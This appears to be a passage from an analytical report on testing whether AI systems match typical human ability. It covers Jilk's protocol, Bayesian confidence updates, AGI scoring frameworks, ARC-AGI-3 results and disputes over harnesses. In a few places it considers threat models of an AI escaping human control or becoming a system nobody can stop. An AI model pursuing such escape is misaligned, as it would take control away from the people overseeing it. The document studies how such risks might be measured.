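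People can stop something harmful during the slow human stage, and this company voluntarily gave up part of that stage within a year, although nobody there lost control of anything. Sandberg had warned in 2018 that speed can reduce safety where there is pressure to compete. I would not count on human slowness as a safeguard where people have good commercial reasons to remove it.

The broadest evidence comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Developers who had adopted every type of AI tool, including the most autonomous, made 180% more commits, which are saved sets of changes to a program. They worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of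 new apps rose, but their total use did not.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the previous stage's output grows without limit and human effort stays the same, the current stage's output grows by a factor of at most

(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here θ is the percentage by which the stage's output rises when its supply from the previous stage rises by 1%, and σ measures how easily that supply can replace human effort. The formula holds when σ is below 1, and they estimate it at 0.25. If θ is 0.5, a value invented for illustration, the factor is 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26. An unlimited supply of code would then raise the next stage's output by only 26%. This limit is tighter than the one Amdahl's law gives, partly because people in the model cannot move the time they save to the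 stage that needs it.

These results are a good reason to doubt that a tenfold gain in writing code means a tenfold gain in useful software, but they are weaker evidence about harm. An intruder doesn't need reviewers to approve an attack or customers to download it, so the stages that slow ordinary releases may not slow an attack. An attack would face other delays, such as waiting for a victim to open a message, which Demirer and colleagues didn't measure. They also studied people using AI tools, who face different obstacles from a system acting alone.

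### Does a faster mind stay as able?

Under the copying-and-speed premise, a tester could establish that a machine thinks as well as a person, and an engineer could then speed it up without reducing its ability. This works if the speed comes from faster hardware, which performs the same computation sooner and so gives the same answers. Shortening the computation or switching to a smaller model usually makes the answers worse.

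Current models often get their best scores by writing out more intermediate reasoning before they answer. This tends to help on difficult problems in mathematics or programming, up to a point. On the same hardware, ten times as much reasoning takes about ten times as long. A developer can therefore choose between faster answers and more accurate ones, and a published score may come from the slower setting.

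Suppose people score 75% on a test and spend two minutes on each question. A model also scores 75%, but it needs 20 minutes per question, and its score falls to 50% if it has to answer in two. By the usual standard it has reached human level, but it works at a tenth of human speed. Hardware ten times faster would only bring it level with people, and it would need hardware 100 times faster to think as well as they do at ten times their speed. A second model that scored 75% at two seconds per question would already be 60 times faster than people. The score alone doesn't distinguish these models, although the premise applies much more readily to the second.

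Developers also have to divide their computing power between running more copies and running each copy faster. A data centre with only enough capacity to run a million copies at human speed cannot run all of them at 100 times that speed, so it is wrong to multiply the largest estimate of copies by the largest estimate of speed.

Test designers disagree about whether to count speed as a separate ability. Hendrycks and colleagues score it as one of ten abilities in their 2025 definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) leave it out of the ten mental faculties in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework, because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections. They still want testers to measure it across all the faculties, since an assistant that fixes a programming error in one minute is more useful than one that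 takes six hours.

The DeepMind approach is better for judging a threat. If speed is only one part of a total score, a slow system can make up for it with knowledge, and readers can't tell from the total whether the system needed seconds or hours. Reporting accuracy at several time limits, alongside the time people took, gives readers the information the premise requires.

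## How would a test built on this argument work?

Jilk designed his 2021 protocol to show how confident an observer should be in a claim such as "this system at least matches people in the breadth and depth of its thinking". A tester gives the system a series of question sets, called challenges, and raises or lowers that confidence after each challenge. Anyone can write a challenge, as long as its questions meet certain conditions.

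### How a question qualifies

Each question is a page-sized image, and the answer is typed, mainly because typed answers are easier to collect and mark. An image can include a rough sketch or an ambiguous scene, which can take common sense to interpret. People get pencil and paper but no books or Internet, and the machine gets the digital equivalent.

Whoever writes a question also writes a marking scheme worth up to 100 points, then tries the question on people. Jilk wants people to average between 75% and 90% on open-ended questions, and somewhat more on multiple choice, where guessing helps. If 75% of people know the answer to a question with four options and the rest guess, the average is about 81%. He would reject any question on which people average less than 50% or a reasonably large sample scores 100%.

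Several graders, who should have taught at high-school level or above, mark the human answers. If their marks differ too much, the question is unusable. He gives a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of five points as an example of good agreement.

The sample consists of adults who share a first language, and perhaps a nationality. A much broader sample would make it hard to find questions that most people can answer, while a narrower one would allow questions about local customs. A critic who suspects that a question depends on such customs can try it on a wider group with the same first language, and reject it if the group's average score is too low.

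For the test itself, the system and a new group of people answer the same questions. The same graders mark all the answers without knowing which came from the system.

### Why the questions are ordinary

Most of these choices follow from the premise about copying and speed. If ordinary ability is enough for a threat, a test of expert knowledge measures the wrong thing. A system with the abilities of a capable shop assistant could fail a law exam and still be the threat Jilk has in mind. He also notes that challengers free to ask obscure questions could make any system fail. Wrongly failing a system is the worse kind of error in a test of danger, because it makes a threatening system look harmless.

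For the same reason, the protocol demands little creativity. One sample task is to write two rhyming lines about the weather. Others are to explain how to get into a locked house and to give two possible reasons why a garage door is open. The last two test resourcefulness and the ability to guess at explanations, which he considers the creative abilities most relevant to risk. The protocol doesn't require a body either.

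The protocol tests breadth before depth because machines already outperformed people at narrow tasks in 2021, and nobody had lost control of them as a result. Jilk fears a machine with no major gap in its abilities that people could exploit. The protocol fits the premise less well on speed, because he sets no time limit.

### Building a solution to the test

Once a test is public, designers can prepare a system for it without giving the system the ability the test is supposed to measure. Jilk calls this "test protocol engineering". His extreme example is a program that recognises each published question and looks up the answer. More often, a designer works out how to solve a kind of puzzle and writes the method into software, so the program can solve the puzzle without having worked out the method itself.

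His main remedy is to use questions that the designers have never seen, from a different challenger each time. The same system, with the same data and training, must take every challenge, so that nobody can adjust it between challenges. A person can answer varied, ordinary questions without being retrained, and a machine with similar abilities should be able to do so too. A system's results on old questions still help to set the starting confidence. Someone also has to examine how the system works and how its designers trained it, to judge whether it is likely to handle anything new.

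Test questions are hard to keep secret because many AI models run on their developer's own computers, and the questions have to pass through those computers. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe their competition, which uses puzzles made of coloured grids. They keep one set of puzzles fully private, but another has been through commercial companies' systems, and they acknowledge some risk that it has leaked.

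Developers can also know what kind of question to expect even when the questions are secret. The winning entry in that competition relied heavily on artificially generated training data, and it trained itself further on the examples in each new puzzle during the test. Jilk's protocol should resist the first method better, because challengers can put almost anything on a page, not just grids. It is less clear how his same-system rule applies to the second, because the network changes slightly with each puzzle even though nobody retrains the system between challenges.

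The rule also has to cover more than the model, because a model's results depend on its harness, the software that controls its inputs, memory and tools. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including built-in tools, and giving the people in the comparison the same tools. Jilk instead denies reference materials to everyone.

### From passes to confidence

As an example, Jilk suggests that a system with good results on published questions and a promising design might start with a confidence of 10–20%. Passing a difficult and varied new challenge might then add 10%. He doesn't derive either figure or say exactly what score counts as a pass. Adding ten percentage points for each pass can't be a general rule, because nine passes would take a system from 15% to 105%.

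Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives consistent figures once someone supplies the missing values. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A confidence of 15% means odds of 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. After a pass, the tester multiplies the odds by

P(pass | human level) / P(pass | below human level)

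and after a failure by the corresponding ratio for failures. Suppose that a human-level system passes a challenge 90% of the time and a lesser system 60% of the time. These values are invented. Each pass then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and each failure by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25.

| Results so far | Confidence that the system is at human level |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| 1 pass | 21% |
| 3 passes | 37% |
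| 5 passes | 57% |
| 10 passes | 91% |
| 10 passes, then 1 failure | 72% |

Jilk wants confidence to rise moderately after a good result and fall sharply after a very poor one. The invented values have this effect, since one failure cancels between three and four passes. A single failure still falls far short of disproving human-level ability, because a system at that level would fail at least one of ten challenges about 65% of the time.

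The pass rate of lesser systems affects the result much more than the starting figure does. If the tester starts at 10% or 20% instead of 15%, ten passes raise confidence to about 86% or 94%. With a 15% start, if lesser systems pass 80% of the time, ten passes raise confidence only to 36%, but if they pass 30% of the time, five passes raise it to 98%. Testers would have to estimate the pass rate of lesser systems from ones they already knew to be below human level, and the estimate would go out of date as those systems improved.

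The calculation also assumes that challenges are independent, so that a lesser system which has passed nine is no more likely than before to pass the tenth. This assumption fails if the challenges resemble each other. Suppose half of all lesser systems are as good as people at the kind of question challengers like to ask, and pass 90% of the time, while the other half pass 30% of the time. The average is still 60%, but ten passes now raise confidence that a system is human-level from 15% to only 26%. Further passes add almost nothing, because a lesser system that is good at this kind of question passes as often as a human-level one.

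More varied challenges would help. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) gives similar advice, on the grounds that success across diverse tests is harder to attribute to chance or shortcuts. Using different challengers, as Jilk proposes, should add variety, though perhaps not much if they all draw on the same well-known puzzles. A tester who reports 91% after ten passes should also show that the challenges required different abilities.

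### Objections that Jilk considers

One objection is that the protocol leaves out learning, because it forbids further training between challenges. Jilk replies that a question can include new information that the system must use to answer, such as the rules of a simple game for which it must find the best move. He also thinks that a system must already have learned a great deal to answer everyday questions. He concedes that the protocol could miss learning that takes a long time or depends on experience. This would be a serious omission, because the case for worrying about copies of an ordinary mind depends on such learning.

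He expects that a system would need a real or simulated body during training to understand questions about space and movement. If so, good answers to such questions would be indirect evidence of physical understanding. That was a guess about how machines would learn, and the test cannot check it.

The most serious objection he considers is that a dangerous system might think nothing like a person. He replies partly that no single measure deals with every risk, and that researchers may not agree on a fully general test of intelligence until after someone has built a system that nobody can stop. The rest of his reply relies on his 2017 argument that an intelligence explosion requires human-like concepts.

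Jilk uses "human-like concepts" to mean words tied to rich, overlapping impressions of the things they refer to. These concepts would help a system foresee how people might attack it, and would also give it access to what people already know. Human knowledge is stored mainly in words, diagrams and tools, which he argues are of little use without the concepts behind them. For example, to apply physics equations that refer to the speed of light, a system has to know what light is, recognise it in unfamiliar forms, and understand the instruments that detect it. A system that couldn't do this would have to rediscover much of physics and engineering before it could build better computers.

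He concludes that if such concepts appeared in a machine, they would be a warning that superintelligence may be close, perhaps early enough for people to intervene. But he acknowledges that people might build a superintelligence directly, without an intelligence explosion.

In 2017 Jilk thought that no AI system had this ability and that it would probably take one or more scientific breakthroughs. Language models, which learn largely from text, can now use written knowledge well enough to translate large programs and find unknown security flaws. They may have acquired something like the concepts he describes, in which case his warning sign has already appeared. But if a machine can use human knowledge without such concepts, there is less reason to expect a self-improving system to think like a person. Correct answers on a test can't show which of these is true. Jilk advised testers to inspect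 the mechanism as well as the behaviour, but that is difficult in a large neural network because what it has learned is spread over billions of numbers.

A machine's high score on a test designed for people can be misleading. The abstract of the NeurIPS talk *On the Science of “Alien Intelligences”* says that AI systems have beaten people on many tests of human-like abilities yet still struggle, in ways people don't, with real tasks that need those abilities. We can reasonably expect a person who correctly answers a page of questions about household repairs to be able to mend a tap, but someone would have to check whether a machine that gave the same answers could do it.

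### One person and many people

Jilk assumes that average human scores can stand in for the scores of a single typical person, although at one point he describes this person as "motivated and bright", which most people are not. He says researchers should check this assumption. The average score on each question doesn't show how any one person does on all of them.

Suppose that people average 80% on each of ten questions. Everyone might get eight right and two wrong, with different people missing different questions, or 80 people in 100 might get all ten right and the other 20 none. A machine that misses two questions would be typical of the first group but unlike anyone in the second. The blind-spot argument is about gaps in a single mind, so a tester needs to know which group the machine is being compared with, but the averages are the same for both.

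Group results can also make people look more capable than most individuals are. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study in which 458 members of the public played puzzle games without instructions. The organisation calls the games 100% solvable by humans because at least two people solved each one. But in the 25 games with published results, only 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. If only completing a game counts as success, none of the 25 would fall within Jilk's range of 75–90%.

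Burnell and colleagues avoid part of the problem by comparing a system with individuals. For each of their ten mental faculties, they would calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms. But a system that beats the median person in all ten still isn't equivalent to a typical human. Only about one person in a thousand would be above the median in all ten if the faculties were unrelated, and half of people would be if the faculties were perfectly correlated. The true figure must be in between, so a typical human probably has several scores below the median.

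### What doesn't fit on a page

The protocol contains no long tasks. Escaping from human control, or learning a trade well enough to be worth copying, would take many steps over days or months. The system would have to remember what it had done, notice when a plan was failing and keep going after setbacks. Questions that someone can answer in one sitting test very little of this ability.

A system can score high on short questions and still fail at long tasks. If it gets each step right 90% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes, it will complete a 30-step task about 4% of the time. People make mistakes at a similar rate in many jobs but still finish the work, because they notice their mistakes and go back and fix them. A written question about how a system would recover from a mistake tests only whether it can describe a good recovery, not whether it can carry one out.

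Jilk's protocol would be unlikely to detect an inability to store long-term memories, for example, even though this would be a major blind spot by his own reasoning. A system that forgot everything overnight could still pass every challenge, provided that each page contained all it needed. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) found that storing long-term memories was a critical weakness of the AI systems of its time.

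A tester could add week-long tasks with interruptions and changing information, and score people on them as well. These tasks would cost far more, and the tester would learn less about breadth per hour. The tester would also have to drop the page-sized format, which makes it practical to try many different challenges.

### Has anyone run it?

No one appears to have published a report of running the protocol, and Jilk's paper contains no trial results. The number of human answers required may be one reason. If 80% of people answer a right-or-wrong question correctly, a sample of 50 gives a margin of error of about 11 points either way, too wide to show that the true average lies between 75% and 90%. A sample of 400 reduces the margin to about four points. With 400 people per question, ten challenges of 20 questions each would require 80,000 human answers, before any grading or the tests with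 new people.

Jilk suggested collecting answers and grades through online services such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. That would need more care now than in 2021, because workers can paste a question into a chatbot and submit its answer as their own. Grading with AI models would save money, but *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* warns that questions that are hard for the model being tested may also be hard for the model grading it.

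Burnell and colleagues made the closest later proposal. They also want unseen tasks and a broad sample of adults, but they require the adults to have at least the equivalent of a high-school education. They add an independent audit of the tasks and results. Their test would produce a profile of strengths and weaknesses rather than a continually updated level of confidence in a single claim. They judged existing tests inadequate, with large gaps in areas such as learning, attention and social understanding. In March 2026 they announced a public contest, with $200,000 in prizes, to design the missing tests.

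## How do present systems score on tests of typical human ability?

Without results from Jilk's protocol, evidence about how AI systems compare with ordinary people has to come from other tests. *A Definition of AGI* adds up points for ten mental abilities, and ARC-AGI-3 counts the moves a system needs to win unfamiliar games. Google DeepMind's framework would rank a system against a sample of adults. Each defines the typical human differently, so a 40-point gap on one test can't be compared with a 40-point gap on another.

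### Points for ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* compares AI systems with a well-educated adult on ten abilities. Each ability is worth ten points, and a system that scores all 100 counts as AGI. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over more than a century by giving people many different tests and finding which scores rise and fall together. The table gives the results for two of OpenAI's models.

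| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 gained most in reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Both models scored zero on storing long-term memories, which includes remembering the gist of a story, recalling what happened at a particular time and place, and continuing to follow a correction from an earlier conversation.

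Parts of the framework set a standard well above Jilk's typical human. Sample questions cover the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture, and the mathematics includes calculus. Many capable adults would lose points on these, although few would have trouble with another sample question, about what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. Burnell and colleagues count this framework among earlier efforts that lack robust comparisons with human performance. Nobody knows what an ordinary person would score on it, so a score of 57% does not mean that a system is 57% of the way to ordinary human ability.

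The score is also out of date. In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Anyone can assess a newer model by hand, because the framework describes kinds of task, not specific questions. But two assessors who choose different questions could reach different totals for the same model.

### What a total can hide

A system with full marks for nine abilities and zero for storing memories would score 90%. A person with the same profile would have profound amnesia. They might converse well for an hour but couldn't learn a trade, and the total score would not show this.

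*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the scores so that a weak ability costs more. It uses a family of averages,

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

where each s is a system's score for one ability, as a fraction of full marks, and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, the weakest abilities count for more. At p = 0 the formula turns into the geometric mean (for ten scores, the tenth root of their product), and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. With just two abilities, scored 0.9 and 0.1, the three averages are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.18.

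No value of p is obviously correct, so the measure averages the results over all values from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%. GPT-5's ordinary average is 58%, which is the paper's starting figure and one percentage point above the published total.

Most of GPT-5's drop comes from its zero for storing memories. For any p of zero or below, a single zero pulls the whole average down to zero, so half the range of p contributes essentially nothing. The imaginary system with nine perfect abilities and one zero would score only about 36%. The paper also describes a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 whose score for storing memories rises from zero to three points out of ten, with everything else unchanged. Its ordinary total would rise by three points, but its recalculated score would more than double, to about 54%. The 24% is therefore good evidence that something is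 missing, but it doesn't reliably show how much work remains.

The paper defends the figure by citing GPT-5's scores of about 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, the grid puzzles from ARC Prize's 2025 competition. The figure and those scores may have agreed by coincidence. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4% on the same puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), but we can't tell whether the two measures still agree without Opus 5's scores for the ten abilities.

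For Jilk's argument, the zero in the table is more informative than either total, since it points to a major gap.

### A rank for each ability

Google DeepMind's framework avoids the problem by giving a system a separate percentile rank for each of ten faculties, with no total score. The faculties are perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning and self-restraint, problem solving and social cognition.

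Burnell and colleagues think that a system with a significant weakness in even one of the ten faculties would probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do. Jilk's idea of a blind spot is similar. They expect a system above the median in all ten to do well in many real situations. Even a system that outranked 99% of people in every faculty would need further scrutiny, because no sample of tasks covers everything people can do.

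Ranks can mislead too, because they don't show how far apart the scores are. If almost everyone answers 95% to 100% of questions about everyday social situations correctly, a system that answers 93% correctly would rank near the bottom despite making few mistakes. On a set of puzzles where the median person solves 10%, a system that solves 15% would rank above most people and still fail 85% of the puzzles. Readers would need the raw scores alongside the ranks, and a measure of chance variation, since the same model can do well on a task one day and badly the next.

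The framework in the March 2026 paper defines its typical human more carefully than the other two tests do, but the paper only gives profiles of hypothetical systems, not scores for real ones.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a player learns an unfamiliar game, rather than testing a list of abilities. The ARC Prize Foundation describes the design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level of each game is easy and teaches the basic moves, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. The designers left out words, numbers, recognisable pictures and anything too much like an existing game, so general knowledge helps little.

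Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are for testing companies' models, and 55 are for a competition. The foundation deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, and harder, because it suspects that models had trained on many puzzles resembling its older ones. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly took the number 3 to mean green and 6 to mean magenta. The older puzzles use this code, but nobody had given it to the model.

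For each level, the score is

(human actions / machine actions)²

with a cap slightly above 100%. If a person needs 10 actions and a machine needs 100, the machine gets (10/100)², or 1%. A machine that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25%. Only moves in the game count, and the machine can think for as long as it likes between them.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the score and the last is worth a third. A model that plays the first three levels as efficiently as a person and then gets stuck scores 40%. So does a model that finishes all five with about 1.6 times as many actions as a person on each. The difference between getting stuck and being somewhat inefficient seems important if the question is whether a system can cope with something new.

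Official runs also stop when a model has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The machine in the 10-against-100 example would therefore be stopped before it finished and score zero, while the slowest possible success scores 4%. A model that finished the first two of five levels in every game at that pace would total 0.8%, so a score below 1% doesn't mean that a model failed every level.

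The human baseline comes from ten members of the public, who try each game for the first time at a test centre in San Francisco. For each level, the foundation takes the median number of actions among those who finished it, so people who gave up don't affect the baseline. On the public games, only 42% of attempts succeeded, and OpenAI estimates from the records that the average tester would score 48%. Alberto claims in his newsletter, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, that people reliably score above 90%, but that is hard to reconcile with so many failed attempts. If OpenAI's estimate is about right, a score of 100% describes someone much better at these games than the typical tester.

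The baseline has also changed. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that at launch it was the second-best of the ten players. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% against that baseline. The April revision used the median finisher instead and made some other changes, and Opus 4.6 then scored 0.50%. The revision makes little difference at scores this low, but it would have mattered for a model close to human level.

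### From under 1% to nearly 100%

Scores on the 55 games used to test companies' models rose very quickly after the launch in March 2026. Every row in this table except the last comes from the foundation's standard set-up.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (best at launch, March) | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.16% |
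| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's own memory features | 99.9% |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined records of play to find out why the early models failed. According to the summary in Rodionov (2026), *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, models would work out what one move did but not the general rule, treat a new game as if it were a familiar one, or finish an easy level without learning anything they could use on the next.

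ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's jump to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises the possibility that Anthropic trained the model on similar games. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games became public, but there is no proof that it trained the model this way. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on one game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on this kind of game.

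This is a question of construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A person who had practised a thousand similar games would also do better, but we wouldn't conclude that they had become a faster learner in general. The private games reduce the problem because they differ from the public ones, but they still share a grid, a few keys and a series of levels. One private test is weak evidence against a thirty-point score, but it is still a reason to want results from unfamiliar tasks of a different kind before calling any of these models a general learner.

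Astra's results are harder to attribute to brute force. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model, using OpenAI's memory features and its highest reasoning setting, took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. Astra invented a notation for each game, in which a short line of symbols recorded where things were and what to do next. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing many more actions than people, even when they won. It now says that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

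### The dispute over the harness

The gap between Astra's two scores comes from the harness. At launch the foundation gave every model the same short instructions and no tools, and let it carry its own written reply from one turn to the next. The foundation wanted to measure the model, and worried that a score with a clever harness would partly reflect the intelligence of the harness's designers. Its example was Opus 4.6, which scored 0% alone on a version of one game and 97.1% with a harness from researchers at Duke University. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

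OpenAI objected in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's models work through a problem in private reasoning before they reply. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded this reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also cut off the oldest part.

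OpenAI then turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history where the official harness would cut it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. Some people compare the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.16%, which is unfair to Opus 5 because its score comes from the harder private games.

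François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize and designed the test, accepted part of the objection. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format. He would allow general settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report both the settings and the cost. He admitted that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less equal. ARC Prize had decided to publish both kinds of result by the time it tested Astra.

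Testing models with the same minimal harness shows how they compare when each has to decide for itself what to write down, while testing a system with its developer's harness shows what a customer could get it to do. The developer's harness seems closer to how the human testers played, since they could remember their earlier moves. Under the minimal harness, a person would have to solve each game from notes alone. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to do this, and Astra does fairly well at it.

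Under the standard harness, Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. Under OpenAI's harness, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning turned off. In these games, keeping track of its earlier conclusions apparently helped Astra more than doing more reasoning about each move.

Harnesses can change the result for a weaker model even more. Rodionov ran GPT-5.6 Sol inside Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, where it could write and run its own code. In one version of his set-up, the model finished every level of the public games with an efficiency of about 99% relative to people. The same model has therefore scored 13.3%, 38.3% and about 99% on the same 25 games. Rodionov warns that the games were public before the model came out and that he didn't test it on hidden ones. The human testers also had no computer to write programs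 on, and a test that gives the model one measures the model and its tools together.

The format in which a model receives a game may affect its score. People see a picture, but the official test sends the model the grid as text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first level of one game in different formats. Given a grid of numbers, the model used 200 to 300 moves and never reached the goal. Given a picture, it needed 12 to 24 moves. When it also had a description of the scene and could run code, it needed six, compared with about ten for a person. This was a single trial on a single level. The foundation argues that the text format isn't what limits models, since a model succeeded with text using the Duke harness. But that harness let the model process the grid with code, which may have allowed it to avoid the difficulty.

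Banwait also built a system around a small model that anyone can download, and in November 2026 he reported a score of 16.53 on the hidden competition games. The winner of the competition's first milestone had scored 1.21. The rules limit entries to one graphics processor and nine hours for the whole set, with no Internet connection, so the result can't be compared directly with Astra's. The score still suggests that some of the ability is spreading to cheap systems outside the largest companies.

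### What a run costs

Astra's 62.7% score cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 games, and its 99.9% score cost $18,817, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session in which they tried about nine games, or $12.78 a game, plus $5 for each game they completed. Astra's 99.9% run therefore cost around 20 times as much per game as a person who finishes the game, although many people don't finish.

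Less reasoning didn't make the standard runs cheaper. At the medium setting, Astra scored only 38.6% and cost $48,090, nearly twice as much as the best standard run, presumably because a model that makes more mistakes uses more turns. The price of a given result can therefore fall quickly as models improve, so today's price is weak evidence that copies will stay expensive.

ARC Prize also calculates that the electricity to run a human brain during a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. That figure is of little use for comparing labour costs, because an employer has to pay the person's wages.

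The costs bear on the copying-and-speed premise, since a thief could not yet run millions of copies of a system that costs hundreds of dollars to do what a person does in a few minutes of play. The action counts are less useful for judging that premise. The scoring rule doesn't count thinking time, so a system could beat every person on actions while taking a day over each move. ARC Prize reports that Astra's runs were about 3.7 times faster with OpenAI's harness than with ARC Prize's own, but that doesn't compare the model's speed with a person's.

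### Three versions of the typical human

| Test | Who sets the human standard | What counts as reaching it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Definition of AGI* | A well-educated adult | Full marks for all ten abilities | GPT-5: 57% (2025) |
| Google DeepMind's framework | A representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary education | No single pass mark; one profile is above the median in all ten faculties | Only hypothetical profiles in the 2026 paper |
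| ARC-AGI-3 | The median first-time player among those who finish a level | The same efficiency, averaged over unseen games | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (2026) |

DeepMind's sample is the closest to Jilk's ordinary adult, although it leaves out people who didn't finish school. *A Definition of AGI* compares systems with a person who knows more than most adults. The ARC-AGI-3 baseline requires no education, but it includes only people good enough at puzzles to finish the level, so "typical" there means typical of those people.

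The choice of human baseline can determine when a machine seems to have reached human level. If the average tester scores about 48% on the public games, and presumably less on the harder private ones, then Astra had already passed the average tester with its score of 62.7% under the less favourable harness. Opus 5, at 30.16%, might have been close. Neither score reaches human level by the official baseline.

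### Has AI reached human level?

In the spring of 2026, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that the head of the chip company Nvidia and the physicist who invented the term AGI had both recently said AGI was already here.

The most careful argument on that side comes from a 2026 Comment in Nature by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego. As Johnson describes it for the university, they start with what we require of people. No individual knows everything or can do every mental task, and people misremember and make things up, yet we don't deny that they have general intelligence. A mind doesn't need a body that moves either, as the physicist Stephen Hawking showed. Chen and colleagues think critics hold machines to standards that most people would fail, such as being perfectly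 reliable or making revolutionary discoveries.

They then sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The next is expert work, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is scientific breakthroughs that very few people achieve. In their view, leading models have reached the first two tiers, and general intelligence doesn't require the third.

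Conversation can be assessed with a Turing test, in which judges exchange text messages with a person and a machine and decide which is human. In March 2025, researchers at San Diego found that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they chose the actual person. This is strong evidence that a machine can chat like a person, but weaker evidence of equal ability, since a machine equivalent to a person would be chosen about as often as one. GPT-4.5 came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which both score zero for storing long-term memories, so it presumably had the same gap, which a short conversation wouldn't expose.

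The expert tier has a similar weakness. If a person wins a medal in mathematics, we can assume they have many simpler abilities, because these abilities tend to go together in people. GPT-5 has full marks for mathematics and none for remembering what happened last week, so an olympiad medal is much weaker evidence of other abilities when a machine wins it. This is also a difficulty for *A Definition of AGI*, whose ten abilities come from the way scores cluster in people. Burnell and colleagues, whose list also comes from human psychology, accept that some of its parts may not matter for machines and that machines may have abilities that people lack.

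In March 2026, ARC-AGI-3 looked like the best evidence against Chen and colleagues, because the leading models couldn't play simple games that some untrained people finish in minutes. By September, most of that evidence was gone. Chollet had said at the launch that rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, and ARC Prize calls Astra a step change, but still doesn't call it AGI. ARC Prize had said in advance that a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The games cover only a small part of that ability, because they have fixed rules and a definite way to win, and much of what people learn at work has neither.

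That refusal is consistent with the warning given from the start, and the reason for the warning is sound. The foundation argues in its April paper that reasoning models do best where they can get exact feedback on whether an answer is right. A game provides some of that feedback when it tells the player that a level is finished, but learning to manage a difficult employee provides none.

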